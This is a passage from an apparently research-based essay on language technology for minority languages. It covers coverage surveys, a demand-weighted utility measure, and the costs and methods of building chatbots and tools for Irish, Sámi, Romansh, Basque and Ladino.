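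Li and colleagues left out Zhuang, which has millions of speakers, because two of the newest large multilingual collections do not include it and good data were hard to get. This shortage leaves models with little Zhuang data to learn from and researchers with too little to measure how badly the models do.

Government policy gives Chinese companies little reason to change this. Wang and colleagues describe a shift in the late twentieth century towards a single national language, with a constitutional amendment in 1982 and a law in 2000 that promoted Mandarin in public life. Under China's 2023 rules for generative AI, training data should be accurate and diverse, but the rules do not mention minority languages, and Wang and colleagues found no sign of government pressure to spend money on them. Smaller efforts have included a national conference in 2005 on computing in minority languages and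 an edition of Linux for them. Tibetan and Uyghur have official standing in their own regions, but this has not helped them in chatbots the way Iceland's seat in the United Nations seems to have helped Icelandic.

### Surveys of all the world's languages

The companies' lists cover at most 109 of more than 7,000 languages. To study the rest, researchers have to measure something that exists for every language. Gary Simons and colleagues did this in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, by checking 143 digital platforms for seven kinds of support, from simple content to voice assistants. Khanna and Li report that the study found full support for only 33 languages, or 0.4%. That figure dates from a time when someone had to add each language to each program, so it doesn't show how many languages a chatbot can converse in today.

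Khanna and Li scored all languages on vitality (strength in daily life) and "digitality" (presence online). They base their main argument on the Invisible Giants, the 27% of languages that score high only on vitality. The 6% that score high only on digitality, which they call Digital Echoes, often have an online presence because of religious use, scholars or emigrants.

The sizes of these two groups do not fit Khanna and Li's statement that they divided the languages at the median of each score. They call the languages that are high on both scores Strongholds. If exactly half of all languages lie above each line, then

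Strongholds + Invisible Giants = 50%

Strongholds + Digital Echoes = 50%,

and it follows that there must be as many Digital Echoes as Invisible Giants. Khanna and Li report more than four times as many Invisible Giants. They refer to zero lines when they describe their graph, so they may really have divided the languages at the average. A few languages with enormous amounts of text pull the average for digitality up, which leaves most languages below it. The imbalance between the two groups could then owe a good deal to where the line falls.

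Most of the 2,000 Invisible Giants cannot have millions of speakers each, since so few languages have even one million. Elsewhere Khanna and Li write that millions of people "collectively" speak these languages, which is certainly true but would be true even if the languages averaged a thousand speakers each. Small languages got in because of the vitality score, which is high for a language of a few thousand people if all their children learn it.

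The digitality score also counts entries in a catalogue of language archives. Such an entry may be a recording that a linguist made in a village with no internet connection, so some of what counts as presence online doesn't show whether speakers can use their language there. The survey still supports a weaker but important finding, that many healthy languages have almost no text online. Khanna and Li can make that point with Javanese alone, without the two thousand giants.

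### Counting speakers or counting languages

How well the world's languages are served overall depends on whether every person or every language counts equally. Good service in Mandarin, Spanish and English improves the overall picture a lot if people count equally, but hardly at all if languages do. *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig, 2021) introduces a measure that can use either weighting or anything in between.

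They first give each language a utility, u, which is the performance of some technology in that language divided by the best possible performance. Where nobody knows the best possible, they use the best achieved in any language. Then they give each language a share of the world's demand. For a language l with n speakers, the share is

d = n^τ / Σ n^τ,

where the sum runs over all languages. The measure itself is the sum of demand times utility:

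M = Σ d × u.

The score runs from 0, when the technology helps nobody, to 1, when it works perfectly for speakers of every language. Each language is weighted by n^τ, where n is its number of speakers. This makes demand proportional to speakers at τ = 1, while at τ = 0 every n^τ equals 1, so a language spoken in one village has the same weight as Mandarin.

An invented world with three languages shows how much depends on this.

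| Speakers | Utility | Share of demand at τ = 1 | Share of demand at τ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 million | 0.9 | 0.9901 | 0.3333 |
| 10 million | 0.4 | 0.0099 | 0.3333 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.00001 | 0.3333 |

At τ = 1 the measure is 0.9901 × 0.9 + 0.0099 × 0.4, or about 0.895. At τ = 0 it is (0.9 + 0.4 + 0) / 3, or about 0.433. A company could therefore describe the same product as nearly finished or as less than half done. The compromise value τ = 0.5 gives 0.852, much closer to the τ = 1 result, because the square root of a billion is still far larger than the square root of ten thousand.

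The choice of τ matters most when deciding what to improve next. Suppose a team can either raise the largest language from 0.90 to 0.91 or raise the smallest from 0 to 0.9. The first option adds over a thousand times as much to the measure at τ = 1, while the second adds 90 times as much at τ = 0. Which τ is right depends on what one values, so no experiment can settle it. A company that earns the same from every user will behave roughly as if τ were 1, and a company that earns more from rich users will weight demand by income as well.

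Real technologies show the same divide. Blasi and colleagues scored translation from English at about 0.25 when they weighted languages by number of speakers and about 0.005 when they weighted them equally, mainly because published results existed for only 101 languages. Speech synthesis covered the most languages, over 630, but for most of them the quality was about half that of the best English system. Question answering, the task closest to what a chatbot does, had established tests in only 17 languages.

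They also used the measure to suggest priorities. When they balanced the number of speakers against treating every language equally, the priorities were Amharic, Bambara, Bengali, Thai and Yoruba. They also named Kurdish, Urdu and Oromo as large languages with especially poor service. Five years later, ChatGPT's list includes four of these eight (Amharic, Bengali, Thai and Urdu), and Google's includes those four plus Kurdish and Yoruba. Bambara and Oromo are on neither, though about 28 million Oromo speakers do not know English. When they gave more weight to treating every language equally, the priorities became very small languages, namely Aimele, Itelmen, North Sami and Warlpiri, none of which is on any of the lists.

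### Whether money predicts research better than speakers do

Blasi and colleagues then looked at what explains the inequality. They used a program to search more than 60,000 papers on language technology for the names of languages, and tested whether the number of papers on a language depends more on how many speakers it has or on the size of their economy.

In their appendix, Blasi and colleagues compare German with Malayalam, a language of southern India. Each had about 30 million speakers who did not know English. Among the machine translation studies they had collected, the researchers counted 25 on translating German into English and 33 on English into German, but none on Malayalam.

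Nobody had published anything on thousands of the languages, so for the full analysis they used a model with two parts. One part predicts the number of papers, and the other predicts the chance that a language belongs to a group with no papers at all. Each part could use GDP, speaker numbers or neither, which gives nine combinations. They scored each combination by the probability it gave to the true number of papers for a language left out of the fitting. The table shows five of the nine and how far each score fell below the best.

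| Number of papers depends on | Chance of no papers depends on | Shortfall | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | GDP | 0 | – |
| GDP | speakers | 20.2 | 6.3 |
| speakers | GDP | 31.9 | 9.8 |
| speakers | speakers | 69.8 | 13.2 |
| neither | neither | 437.1 | 46.9 |

GDP is a better predictor than speaker numbers, and the difference of 69.8 is more than five times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But speaker numbers alone bring 84% of the improvement that GDP brings over knowing neither (bottom row). Blasi and colleagues point out that the two are strongly correlated, because a language with many speakers usually has a large economy too. They never put both into the same part of the model, so we don't know how much speaker numbers would add once GDP is known.

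The way they estimated GDP limits the result further, especially for minority languages. They gave each language a share of its country's GDP equal to its share of the population. Nahuatl has 1.7 million speakers, about 1.3% of Mexico's population, so they assigned it 1.3% of Mexico's GDP. This assumes that Nahuatl speakers earn as much as the average Mexican. It also makes estimated GDP proportional to the number of speakers for minority languages in the same country. The result shows that languages of rich countries get more papers than equally large languages of poor countries. It doesn't show whether companies or researchers neglect a minority because its members are poorer than their neighbours.

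The pattern in research is at best an indirect sign of how companies behave. A university may study Latin for reasons that would never motivate a company, and companies build a great deal that they never publish. An analysis of the big international conferences also misses work presented elsewhere, such as the 396 papers at Japan's own language technology conference in 2020. Malayalam had no translation studies in 2021 but is now on both ChatGPT's and Google's language lists.

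The same data offer some support for the explanation that blames academic habits. Blasi and colleagues found that papers on many languages get no more and no fewer citations than papers on one. Covering more languages therefore takes researchers extra work without bringing them more of the citations that count for their careers.

### What predicts how well a model does

In *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages*, Arčon, Klemen and colleagues (2026) examined which features of a language go with accurate answers from a model. They sorted 100 languages into three groups by the accuracy of the model's answers, then trained a program to predict each language's group from eight features: the size of its Wikipedia, the availability of data, digital support, vitality, the amount of grammatically annotated text, world region, language family and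 similarity to English.

Wikipedia size was the most important predictor for all three models tested. For GPT-4o, its importance was 0.148, followed by data availability (0.125) and similarity to English (0.105). Language family came last, at 0.019. This suggests that a small language benefits more from a larger Wikipedia than from being related to a widely spoken language.

The result for language family is weaker than it looks, because the 100 languages come from a sample that linguists designed to include as many different families as possible. Few languages in it have a close relative that a model could have learned from. Testing whether Spanish text helps with Asturian, for example, would require a different sample.

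The questions also differ from what people usually ask a chatbot. Arčon and colleagues took them from a reference atlas of grammar. A typical one is whether a language has one word for both hand and arm. A model can answer that about Navajo from an English textbook without being able to write a sentence of Navajo, and it can also write Navajo but get the question wrong. GPT-4o got 36.7% right on average, less than the 53.9% it would have got by always choosing the most common answer among the world's languages. Its best language was Hebrew, narrowly ahead of English, which makes the absence of Hebrew from ChatGPT's list even odder.

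MultiBLiMP, a 2025 project described by Arčon and colleagues, tested whether 42 models assigned higher probability to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones in 101 languages. Accuracy rose strongly with the amount of text in each language in Common Crawl. Here too, models seem to do better in languages with more text, as one would expect from the way they learn.

The commercial explanation is still open, because Arčon and colleagues did not include speaker numbers or GDP among their eight features. Wealth may well affect coverage through text. Rich countries have more schools, newspapers and people with time to edit Wikipedia, so a model trained on what they write will do well in their languages even if nobody at the company thought about revenue. A study could narrow this down by comparing how well text, speaker numbers, income and official status predict which languages real chatbots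 cover. It would also need to track coverage over time, because a comparison at a single moment cannot detect a company's decision to add many languages at once. For example, Google officially supports its open model Gemma 2 only in English, but its successor, Gemma 3, in over 140 languages. The number and wealth of those languages' speakers, and the amount of their text online, did not change enough between the two versions to explain the increase; Google had decided to build a different kind of model.

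## What small-language chatbots have cost to build

People who want a chatbot for a single small language, and can't wait for a company like Google to add it, have had three options: write rules by hand, train a model on whatever text exists, or prompt an existing model, which means giving it instructions and examples without changing its parameters. Most of what we know about the cost of each option comes from the builders' own accounts. Few builders counted their hours, and projects that fail early tend to leave no account, so the work is probably harder than these sources suggest.

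### A scripted chatbot for Irish schools

Many scripted chatbots use AIML (Artificial Intelligence Markup Language), which Richard Wallace and a free-software community developed between 1995 and 2000. Like an ELIZA script, an AIML file pairs patterns with responses. For example, a file for Irish might pair the pattern IS MISE * ("I am" followed by anything) with the response "Dia duit, *! Cá bhfuil tú i do chónaí?" ("Hello, *! Where do you live?"). When a pupil types "Is mise Seán", the program copies "Seán" into the greeting and asks where he lives.

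Such a pair takes a minute to write, but this one contains a mistake. The greeting should be "Dia duit, a Sheáin!" because Irish names change when you address someone. As with the forms of *tad* in Welsh, the author can write a separate pair for every name or add a component that makes the changes.

*Chatbot Technology with Synthetic Voices in the Acquisition of an Endangered Language* describes Taidhgín, an AIML chatbot that Ní Chiaráin and Ní Chasaide built at Trinity College Dublin and presented in 2016. Taidhgín could chat about names, ages, homes, families, hobbies and holidays, which are also topics in the oral exams at Irish secondary schools. It picked each response at random from several suitable ones and usually added a question to keep the pupil talking. If it did not recognise a sentence, it changed the subject to something it had rules for. It also checked for mistakes listed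 in a 1981 study of exam candidates, and worked the correct version of any it found into its response so the conversation could continue.

Pupils had to type, because nobody had yet made a speech recognition system for Irish. They heard the responses in synthetic voices that a Trinity project called ABAIR had already developed for the three main dialects. The monkey was a four-minute video on a loop, and the chatbot ran on a free web service. Ní Chiaráin and Ní Chasaide give no budget, but ABAIR's voices were probably the most expensive part to develop.

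They tested Taidhgín with 228 pupils aged 16 and 17 in 13 schools, ranging from native speakers to teenagers who knew Irish only as a school subject. Each pupil chatted for about 20 minutes, then filled in a questionnaire. Of the pupils, 86% found it attractive as a learning aid and 82% rated it positively for motivation. The voices were clear enough for 73%, but only 57% found them attractive. Several pupils said the monkey sounded old, since its usual voice was that of a middle-aged man from Connemara.

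The ratings show that teenagers enjoyed using something new for 20 minutes, but not that anyone learned Irish or would have come back the following week. Still, a few scripted topics were enough to please users with a narrow purpose, which counts against Bendel and Jabou's general claim that rules cost too much. But if a pupil had asked Taidhgín about a football result, the conversation would soon have returned to a scripted topic such as hobbies.

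### One noun in Skolt Sámi

The component missing from the invented Irish greeting is a finite-state transducer. GiellaLT is a free collection of language tools and code at UiT, the Arctic University of Norway. Its *Language technology for low-resource languages* has a toy transducer for English. One list holds the stems *walk*, *talk* and *pack*. Another holds the endings *-s*, *-ed*, *-ing* and no ending, each with a grammatical label. The transducer can join any stem to any ending, so it covers twelve forms. It also works in reverse, from *walked* to *walk*.

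English verbs like these are easy because the stem stays the same. In Skolt Sámi, a severely endangered language with about 300 native speakers, stems often change. *FST Morphology for the Endangered Skolt Sami Language* (Rueter and Hämäläinen, 2020) gives the example of the noun *algg*, "beginning", which becomes *aalg* in the genitive, "of the beginning", with a longer vowel and a shorter group of consonants.

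To produce *aalg*, the genitive singular of *algg*, the transducer looks up *algg* in its dictionary, which also lists the model word whose pattern the noun follows. In that pattern, the genitive singular has no ending, but it adds two invisible markers to the stem, V2VV ("one vowel becomes two") and XYY2XY. These trigger sound rules that turn *a* into *aa* and *lgg* into *lg*, and the markers then disappear. When the transducer analyses *aalg*, it finds three possibilities, because the accusative singular and the nominative plural look the same as the genitive singular. Other hand-written rules can then use the neighbouring words to eliminate the wrong ones, much as an English reader knows from "the" in "the hit" that "hit" is not a verb.

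Some words are much harder. The verb *tie'tted*, "to know", uses ten different stems.

Rueter and Hämäläinen chose rules because statistical methods for learning word structure need a lot of text, and Skolt Sámi has little. Its written standard is also still developing, so people spell and inflect words in different ways, and a program would need even more text to learn all the variants. Rules were also useful for teaching because the builders could add typical mistakes and label them as mistakes, just as an English checker might store "swimmed" so that it can suggest "swam".

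When the project began in 2013, the transducer partly handled 280 verbs and 828 nouns. By the end of 2018 it had 4,844 verb stems and 23,683 noun stems, and it could produce more than 2.3 million forms. The grammar was more complicated than the available descriptions suggested. A 1991 dictionary listed 56 inflection types for nouns and similar words, but the transducer needed 308. Rueter and Hämäläinen had no text with checked analyses to test it on, so they report how many words it covers but not how often its analyses are correct.

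### What GiellaLT has cost

The Skolt Sámi transducer belongs to GiellaLT. *Unmasking the Myth of Effortless Big Data* (Wiechetek, Hiovain-Asikainen and colleagues, 2022) draws on GiellaLT's experience with about 50 languages to estimate how long such work takes. If a language has an electronic dictionary and a reasonably clear grammar, it takes a couple of months to build a model that covers about 80% of the words in ordinary text. Building a model that can reliably distinguish correct forms from incorrect ones takes years.

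Coverage of 80% is enough for an electronic dictionary that recognises inflected words, but poor for conversation. A ten-word sentence would contain two unrecognised words on average. If unrecognised words occurred at random, the model would cover every word in only about one in nine such sentences (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11).

Sjur Moshagen has led Divvun, one of the two groups behind GiellaLT, since Norway's Sámi Parliament founded it in 2004. According to his *Samisk språkteknologi i 2021*, serious work on spelling checkers for North and Lule Sámi began in 2005, and they were released in 2007. South Sámi followed between 2008 and 2010. In 2011 the group moved to the university and became permanent, and an average of ten people have worked on language technology there since. That adds up to about 100 person-years by 2021, though some of that work was on other languages, such as Faroese and Greenlandic.

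Norway pays for much of this directly. The Norwegian government recorded spending of 8.2 million kroner on Divvun in 2023, rising to 12.9 million in 2024. Kommunal- og distriktsdepartementet, the ministry responsible for Sámi affairs, proposed 13.9 million (well over a million US dollars) for 2026 in its budget summary, *Løyvingar til samiske føremål i statsbudsjettet 2026*. The 2026 amount is about 460 kroner for each of the roughly 30,000 Sámi speakers. A company would struggle to earn that much per speaker each year from subscriptions or advertising.

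Adding another language costs much less, because the groups share everything that does not depend on a particular grammar. Moshagen writes in *Developing Language Technology Tools for Low-Resource Languages* that setting up a new language takes a minute or two in its most basic form, plus 10 to 15 minutes for further settings. When the programmers finish a new kind of tool for one language, such as a grammar checker, the other languages can use the same code. Each language still needs its own linguistic work. Inari Sámi has only about 450 speakers, but Giellatekno, Divvun's partner group, reports that the language now has keyboards, a spelling checker, a translation program and a dictionary that recognises inflected forms.

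Linguistic work is harder to share, even between related languages. The Skolt Sámi transducer began with a description of vowel and consonant length that suited North Sámi, where long vowels go with short consonants and short vowels with long consonants. Skolt Sámi turned out to have words in which both are short. Rueter happened to write separate rules for vowels and consonants, so the correction took little work, but someone had to know the language well enough to notice the problem.

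Wiechetek and colleagues' own project suggests that a community needs more than a linguist, although they conclude that a linguist is all it needs. About half of Moshagen's team are native speakers, who are scarce because of the Nordic countries' former assimilation policies. Almost nobody born before 1975 learned to read and write their own Sámi language, so the people qualified for this work are also in demand as teachers, translators and journalists.

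Upkeep never ends either, because languages change and so does other companies' software. The spelling checkers of 2007 ran in word processors on users' own computers. When office programs moved to the cloud, users could have only the languages that the software company supported, so Sámi users lost their spelling checkers there. The companies later allowed add-ons, but these could not underline misspelled words in the document. On phones, Apple reserved the emoji button for its own keyboards. Divvun considered making a separate emoji keyboard but decided that keeping it up to date would cost far too much. Moshagen calls such extra work a kind of minority-language tax.

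This money has paid for writing tools that people use every day and for parts that a chatbot could use, but it has not produced a chatbot for open conversation. In 2021, two years before GPT-4 appeared, Moshagen wrote that digital assistants existed only for the largest and most economically interesting languages, and he expected this to remain largely true.

### Text that exists and text worth using

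In *Minority Language Wikipedias in an AI-Dominated World*, Scannell estimates that people have very likely written less than a billion words of Irish in all of history, counting every word on paper or computer. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on 15 trillion tokens. If one word made one token, that would be at least 15,000 times as much. Scannell puts the ratio at 30,000, which would mean that only about half a billion words of Irish exist. (An Irish word often makes more than one token, which narrows the gap a little.)

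Much of the Irish text online is also bad. Scannell, who wrote a grammar checker for the language in 2003, says that machine translation has heavily polluted the Irish in Common Crawl and similar collections. Two users who don't know Irish well created most of the articles on the Irish Wikipedia. A team at Dublin City University that is collecting good Irish text found less than 1% of the articles acceptable. Scannell lists typical errors from automatic translation: "bow tie" became the Irish for a tied score, and "values and mores" became "values and more".

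The Dublin collection has 150 million words of high-quality Irish text. That is enough for a great deal of research, but Llama 3.1 was trained on about 100,000 times as many tokens. Developers who want more Irish text have to accept lower quality, and a model trained on that text may learn its errors.

Wiechetek and colleagues describe the same problem for Sámi. They have collected text since 2005 and have 38.94 million tokens of North Sámi, but fewer than three million words of each of the four other Sámi languages in the collection. A comparable Norwegian collection has 18.4 billion words, about 470 times as much as the North Sámi one. But Norwegian also has about 200 times as many speakers, so it has only a little more than twice as much text per speaker. The gap per speaker is this small partly because Norwegian public bodies have to publish in Sámi. Even if North Sámi speakers doubled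 their output, they would still have far too little text to train a model from scratch.

The texts also need correction before they can serve as examples of good usage. When Wiechetek's team marked up 29,527 words of unpublished Lule Sámi text by native speakers, they found 2,827 errors, or about one for every ten words. Lule Sámi has had a standard spelling only since 1983, and few people had a chance to learn it at school.

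Text collections have grown since then. Oepen, Arefyev and colleagues (2026) describe an open collection of 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 languages, twice the amount Meta used for Llama 3.1. But collections of Irish or Sámi text are still limited by how much people have written in those languages.

### An attempt to train on Sámi

In 2024, researchers in Norway and Finland tried to train language models on about 22 million tokens of North Sámi text from Giellatekno and a Sámi academic journal (Paul, Buckchash et al. 2024, *Towards a More Inclusive AI*). Researchers working on Odia, an Indian language, had used ChatGPT to generate additional training text, but Paul and colleagues could not do the same because ChatGPT's North Sámi was not good enough at the time.

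The computing cost very little. Most of the Sámi models finished training within four hours on eight processors, or 32 processor-hours. Scannell gives a figure of 40 million processor-hours for Llama 3.1. At an assumed rental price of $2 per processor-hour, a four-hour Sámi run would cost $64 and training Llama 3.1 would cost $80 million. The Sámi figure is low mainly because there was so little text to process.

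Paul and colleagues' most useful result was that starting from a model that had already learned Finnish, a related language, led to much lower perplexity than starting from random parameters. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A value of 70 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 70 equally likely tokens. The model that started from Finnish had a perplexity of 71.6, compared with 2,130 for the one that started from random parameters.

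Neither figure means that the model could write well. When Paul and colleagues gave the better model a sentence about dogs chasing balls in a park, it continued, "It means that the fish must have become a distinction". It followed a sentence about the smell of dinner with text about the administration of the Sámi Parliament. The English versions come from translation tools, which may have added to the confusion, but the jump to public administration is easy to explain because official documents and news made up more than half of the training text.

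Another of their models had a perplexity of 1.00, the best possible score, but it continued every sentence with a row of full stops.

Nobody had trained the models on conversations either, so they were still some way from being chatbots. Paul and colleagues planned to continue with larger and better-selected data. Later projects have had better models to start from than a Finnish one, including Apertus, the open Swiss model of 2025, and other government-funded models. Bendel mentions IdiomVoice, a project by several Swiss universities for the Romansh variety Sursilvan, which also aims for independence from commercial providers. Because better starting models are now available, the 2024 experiment is weak evidence about what training can achieve for a small language today, but it does show what happens when training depends mostly on text in the language itself.

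### A Vallader chatbot for 500 francs

The Vallader chatbot @llegra, the best-documented case of prompting, had a budget of 500 Swiss francs, then about $500. Oliver Bendel, who works at a Swiss business school, paid for it himself. His first attempt, on GPT-3 in 2022, had produced a Latin chatbot instead of a Romansh one. In February 2023 he tried again with Dalil Jabou, a student who knew no Romansh and did the project for his bachelor's thesis.

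The developers had not yet chosen a variety of Romansh when they found that SlowSoft, a small firm founded by two speech specialists, had already built a text-to-speech program for Vallader. They chose Vallader for that reason, although Sursilvan has more speakers.

Jabou began by training GPT-3 further on four children's books from Lia Rumantscha, the umbrella organisation of the Romansh language associations. When he asked the retrained model a question in Vallader, it produced confused text. After he added a few examples to the prompt, it understood most of what he wrote and sometimes replied in Romansh, but the replies made no sense in context.

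OpenAI released GPT-4 in March. Jabou waited about three weeks for access, and the new model gave sensible answers in Romansh from the first conversation. Developers could not yet train GPT-4 further, so he put everything into the prompt, including an instruction in German always to answer in Vallader, sample conversations, and passages from the children's books with short explanations. Bendel and Jabou say this improved the answers, but they did not measure by how much.

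Putting the chatbot online caused more trouble than the language did. SlowSoft had supplied its speech program for Apple computers, but the rented server ran on Linux, so the program needed adapting. The chatbot was finished in August, six months after the project started.

Neither Bendel nor Jabou could judge the answers properly, so they checked them with a translation program. They also found three Romansh-speaking testers, two of whom spoke Vallader. One was a woman of about 78 whom Bendel met in a mountain village. She listened to an answer, began to translate it into German without being asked, and confirmed that it was Vallader. The other Vallader speaker tested the chatbot in much more detail and found problems that the village test had not revealed. The opening greeting contained a grammatical mistake, and the chatbot used words from Sursilvan and from Rumantsch Grischun, the standard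 language that the authorities use.

The greeting was easy to correct, but the chatbot still drifted into other varieties. Bendel and Jabou suggest that teachers could warn learners about this, since real speakers also borrow words from their neighbours. But learners would not know from a general warning which words are borrowed.

The number of users rose after the Swiss press reported on the project. OpenAI had set a limit of $120 a month and did not respond to several requests to raise it to $300. The chatbot went offline until July 28, closed again on August 11 to save money, and returned in September, but the website has since closed permanently. At $120 a month, five months of use would cost more than the whole development budget.

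### Basque and Ladino

Bendel's next student, Nicolas Lluis Araya, finished a Basque chatbot, kAIxo, in January 2025. It could search a collection of Basque film subtitles and dialogues and add suitable passages to the prompt (retrieval-augmented generation). Users could choose between OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, so the chatbot did not depend on a single provider. Bendel found its Google voice less convincing than SlowSoft's Vallader voice, although Basque has roughly a hundred times as many speakers.

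Volunteers in two rounds of tests were motivated and found the chatbot easy to understand. Bendel estimates that about a thousand people visited the website between August 2024 and August 2025, but nobody analysed the conversations, so we don't know how much these visitors used the chatbot. The University of the Basque Country and several textbook authors did not want to take part, so the team relied on subtitles instead of the carefully edited teaching texts it might otherwise have had.

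A team that included the researcher Carlos Yebra López made a chatbot for Ladino, the language of the Sephardic Jews, which has about 50,000 speakers according to UNESCO. The chatbot, called Estreyika Perez, chats on Telegram in the role of a woman from 19th-century Istanbul. The developer Yebra López approached had earlier helped build a rule-based translator for Ladino. He doubted that a chatbot was possible and expected to need the translator, but it turned out that current language models could already handle some Ladino.

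The main difficulty was keeping Spanish out of the Ladino. Ladino developed from medieval Spanish, and the models tended to use modern Spanish words and grammar, so the team had to write its prompts carefully. GPT-4 had a similar problem with Vallader. A larger related language seems to help a model with a small language but also to contaminate what it writes. Someone who knows the small language well has to spot the contamination, and a programmer can't buy that expertise from OpenAI.

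The team reports enthusiastic feedback from students, some of whom felt an emotional connection to the character. It has not published a budget. The project followed years of work on Ladino translation, synthetic speech and online texts, so even if the project cost little, a chatbot for a language without these resources could cost more.

### What the low budgets leave out

Language models have reduced the money a developer needs to start building a chatbot for a small language. Bendel and Jabou suggest that they have made such chatbots cheap, but the 500 francs Bendel spent on @llegra was not its full cost.

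The largest omission is labour. Suppose that Jabou worked 300 hours on the project and that a professional would have charged 80 francs an hour. Both assumptions are probably low for Switzerland. The work would be worth 24,000 francs, or 48 times the budget, not counting the time of Bendel, a second supervisor and the three testers. A student thesis is a sensible way to build a prototype but less suitable for maintaining one, because students leave when they graduate.

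Other people had also paid for much of what the chatbot used. Romansh has schoolbooks, a public broadcaster and a translation program. Lia Rumantscha provided the children's books, and SlowSoft had created speech data for Vallader and Swiss German in 2016 and 2017. A community whose language has no synthetic voice would have to make one. Wiechetek and colleagues think good synthetic speech needs at least ten hours of recordings. For Lule Sámi, they prepared and proofread more than 74,000 words for professional speakers to read aloud, which should give about 12 hours. An earlier trial with one hour of recordings produced speech that was not quite intelligible.

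Earlier spending need not count for Vallader, because the voice already existed in 2023 and a community deciding what to do next should consider only the further cost. But Bendel and Jabou chose Vallader because it had a voice, so their project cannot show what a chatbot would cost for a typical endangered language. It shows the cost for a language in a rich country with public support, a written literature and a speech program ready to install.

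Depending on a provider also creates risks and work that budgets don't show. OpenAI could limit @llegra's use without answering a message. In early 2024, a fault removed documents that developers had uploaded to many custom versions of ChatGPT, and according to Bendel the company did not inform them directly. A new version of a model can also change how a chatbot behaves, so somebody has to test its Vallader again. Using rule-based tools does not entirely protect developers from such problems, as Divvun's trouble with keyboards and cloud software shows. But Divvun has the code for its tools and can repair them, while Bendel could not repair GPT-4 and had to wait for a better model.

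Moshagen considers the work of writing rules almost negligible compared with collecting enough text for machine learning. Bendel and Jabou reach the opposite conclusion, but they compare rules with renting a model that already knows some of the language. Anyone with the help of a fluent speaker can find out in an afternoon whether such a model exists for their language by asking it a few dozen questions. It would be foolish to spend years writing rules for a chatbot, or months training one, without trying this first.

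The best choice also depends on what people need, such as a chatbot for practising exam topics, a spelling checker or a partner for open conversation. The projects in the table were not all meant to produce the same kind of tool.

| | Hand-written rules | Training on the language's own text | Prompting an existing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | Taidhgín, Skolt Sámi transducer, GiellaLT | North Sámi models of 2024 | @llegra, kAIxo, Estreyika Perez |
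| Money | 13.9 million kroner proposed for Divvun in 2026, for many languages and tools | About $64 of computing per run at an assumed $2 per processor-hour, plus the cost of collecting text | 500 francs for @llegra, plus up to $120 a month and unpaid work |
| Time | A couple of months for 80% of words; years for a reliable model | Under four hours for most runs; years to collect the text | Six months for @llegra |
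| Expertise | Linguists, native speakers, programmers | Machine-learning engineers, people to collect and correct text, native speakers to judge the output | A programmer, native speakers to find errors and drift |
| Upkeep | New words and spelling norms; changes in other companies' software | New training when better text or starting models appear | Monthly fees; new tests when the provider changes the model |
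| Result | Scripted conversation on a few topics; spelling checkers and other writing tools | Text that soon lost its thread | Open conversation, with words from related languages |

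## Experiments that compare hand-written rules with learned models

The projects described so far differ in language, aim and team, so comparing them cannot show whether hand-written rules or learned models achieve more for the same money. Answering that requires giving two groups of people the same task and counting the hours each group works.

### Writing rules against marking examples

*Rule Writing or Annotation* (Ngai and Yarowsky, 2000) compared two ways of getting a program to find simple noun phrases, such as "The man" in "The man ran". Seventeen advanced computer science students wrote rules for bracketing these phrases. One rule might put brackets around any determiner followed by adjectives and nouns, and another might split "New York Friday" into "New York" and "Friday". Seven graduate students bracketed sentences by hand, and a program learned from their work. Both groups started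 with the same 100 correctly bracketed sentences.

After the annotators finished each batch of 50 sentences, the computer trained three versions of the learning program on different parts of the data and selected the 50 sentences on which their outputs differed most, since a program improves little from examples it already handles well. This method, called active learning, roughly halved the amount of text that people had to annotate to reach a given accuracy. Each annotator completed ten batches at an average of 17 minutes per batch, or just under three hours. The rule writers spent 1.5 to 9 hours, with an average of five.

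To compare the two approaches in money, Ngai and Yarowsky proposed a cost model. In slightly simplified notation, it is

cost = I + S × g + T(L + M).

I is the cost of the software people use to annotate or write rules. S is the number of correct sentences they receive at the start, and g is the price of each. T is the number of hours they work, L is their hourly wage, and M is the hourly cost of computing. Annotators and rule writers used the same starting sentences, and Ngai and Yarowsky treated the software cost as shared too. They set wages at $12 an hour for both groups, and computing at 24 cents an hour for annotation and 12 cents for rule writing. At those prices, the average annotator cost about $35 and the average rule writer about $61, on top of the shared costs.

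They measured accuracy with the F-measure, 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the program's brackets that are correct and R is the share of the correct brackets that it finds. The annotators' own brackets scored between 83.86 and 92.92 out of 100, and each trained program scored close to the annotator whose brackets it had learned from. For comparison, the standard program of the time scored 92.0 after training on a large, professionally annotated collection.

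Annotation gave a better average result than rules for every amount of labour. The difference was statistically significant after 100 minutes (P < 0.02) and up to at least two and a half hours (P < 0.05). Beyond that, the rule writers' results varied too much for a firm conclusion. The comparison was biased in favour of rules, because it included only the six best rule writers but all seven annotators. Annotation is also easier to combine, which matters more as a project grows. Two people's annotated sentences can go into one file, whereas their rules tend to interfere with each other.

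Ngai and Yarowsky's experiment was on English, where skilled workers and text were plentiful. The computer could choose the most useful sentences from a large stock of *Wall Street Journal* articles, in which every word already had a part-of-speech label. Two of the annotators were not native speakers, but they knew English well enough for the task. A project for South Sámi, with about 500 speakers, could not count on any of this. Ngai and Yarowsky also left the cost of a correct starting sentence unknown for new languages. Their result is a poor guide for a language that has little text to annotate and where the same linguist would have to do the work, whether writing rules or annotating.

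In 2013, a team that included Jason Baldridge tested conditions closer to those of small languages by timing linguists as they annotated Kinyarwanda and Malagasy for a program that labels parts of speech. Labelling a list of distinct words was the most useful work, provided the software could extend those labels to ordinary text. Such a list is close to a dictionary, which rule writers also need.

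### South Sámi and the case for a combination

A transducer for South Sámi returns every possible reading of a word but does not choose between them. Hämäläinen and Wiechetek (2020), in *Morphological Disambiguation of South Sámi with FSTs and Neural Networks*, trained a neural network to choose. With no South Sámi text to spare for training, they used 26,000 annotated tokens of North Sámi. They removed the words and kept only the grammatical labels, so the network could work on South Sámi without a dictionary linking the two languages.

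The languages differ in grammar, however. South Sámi has separate cases for being in a place and coming from it, while North Sámi uses one case for both. Hämäläinen and Wiechetek therefore wrote six sentence templates for patterns that North Sámi lacks. For each template, a program picked suitable words from a South Sámi dictionary and the transducer inflected them to make 20 artificial sentences, for a total of 120. They tested the network on 1,994 real sentences.

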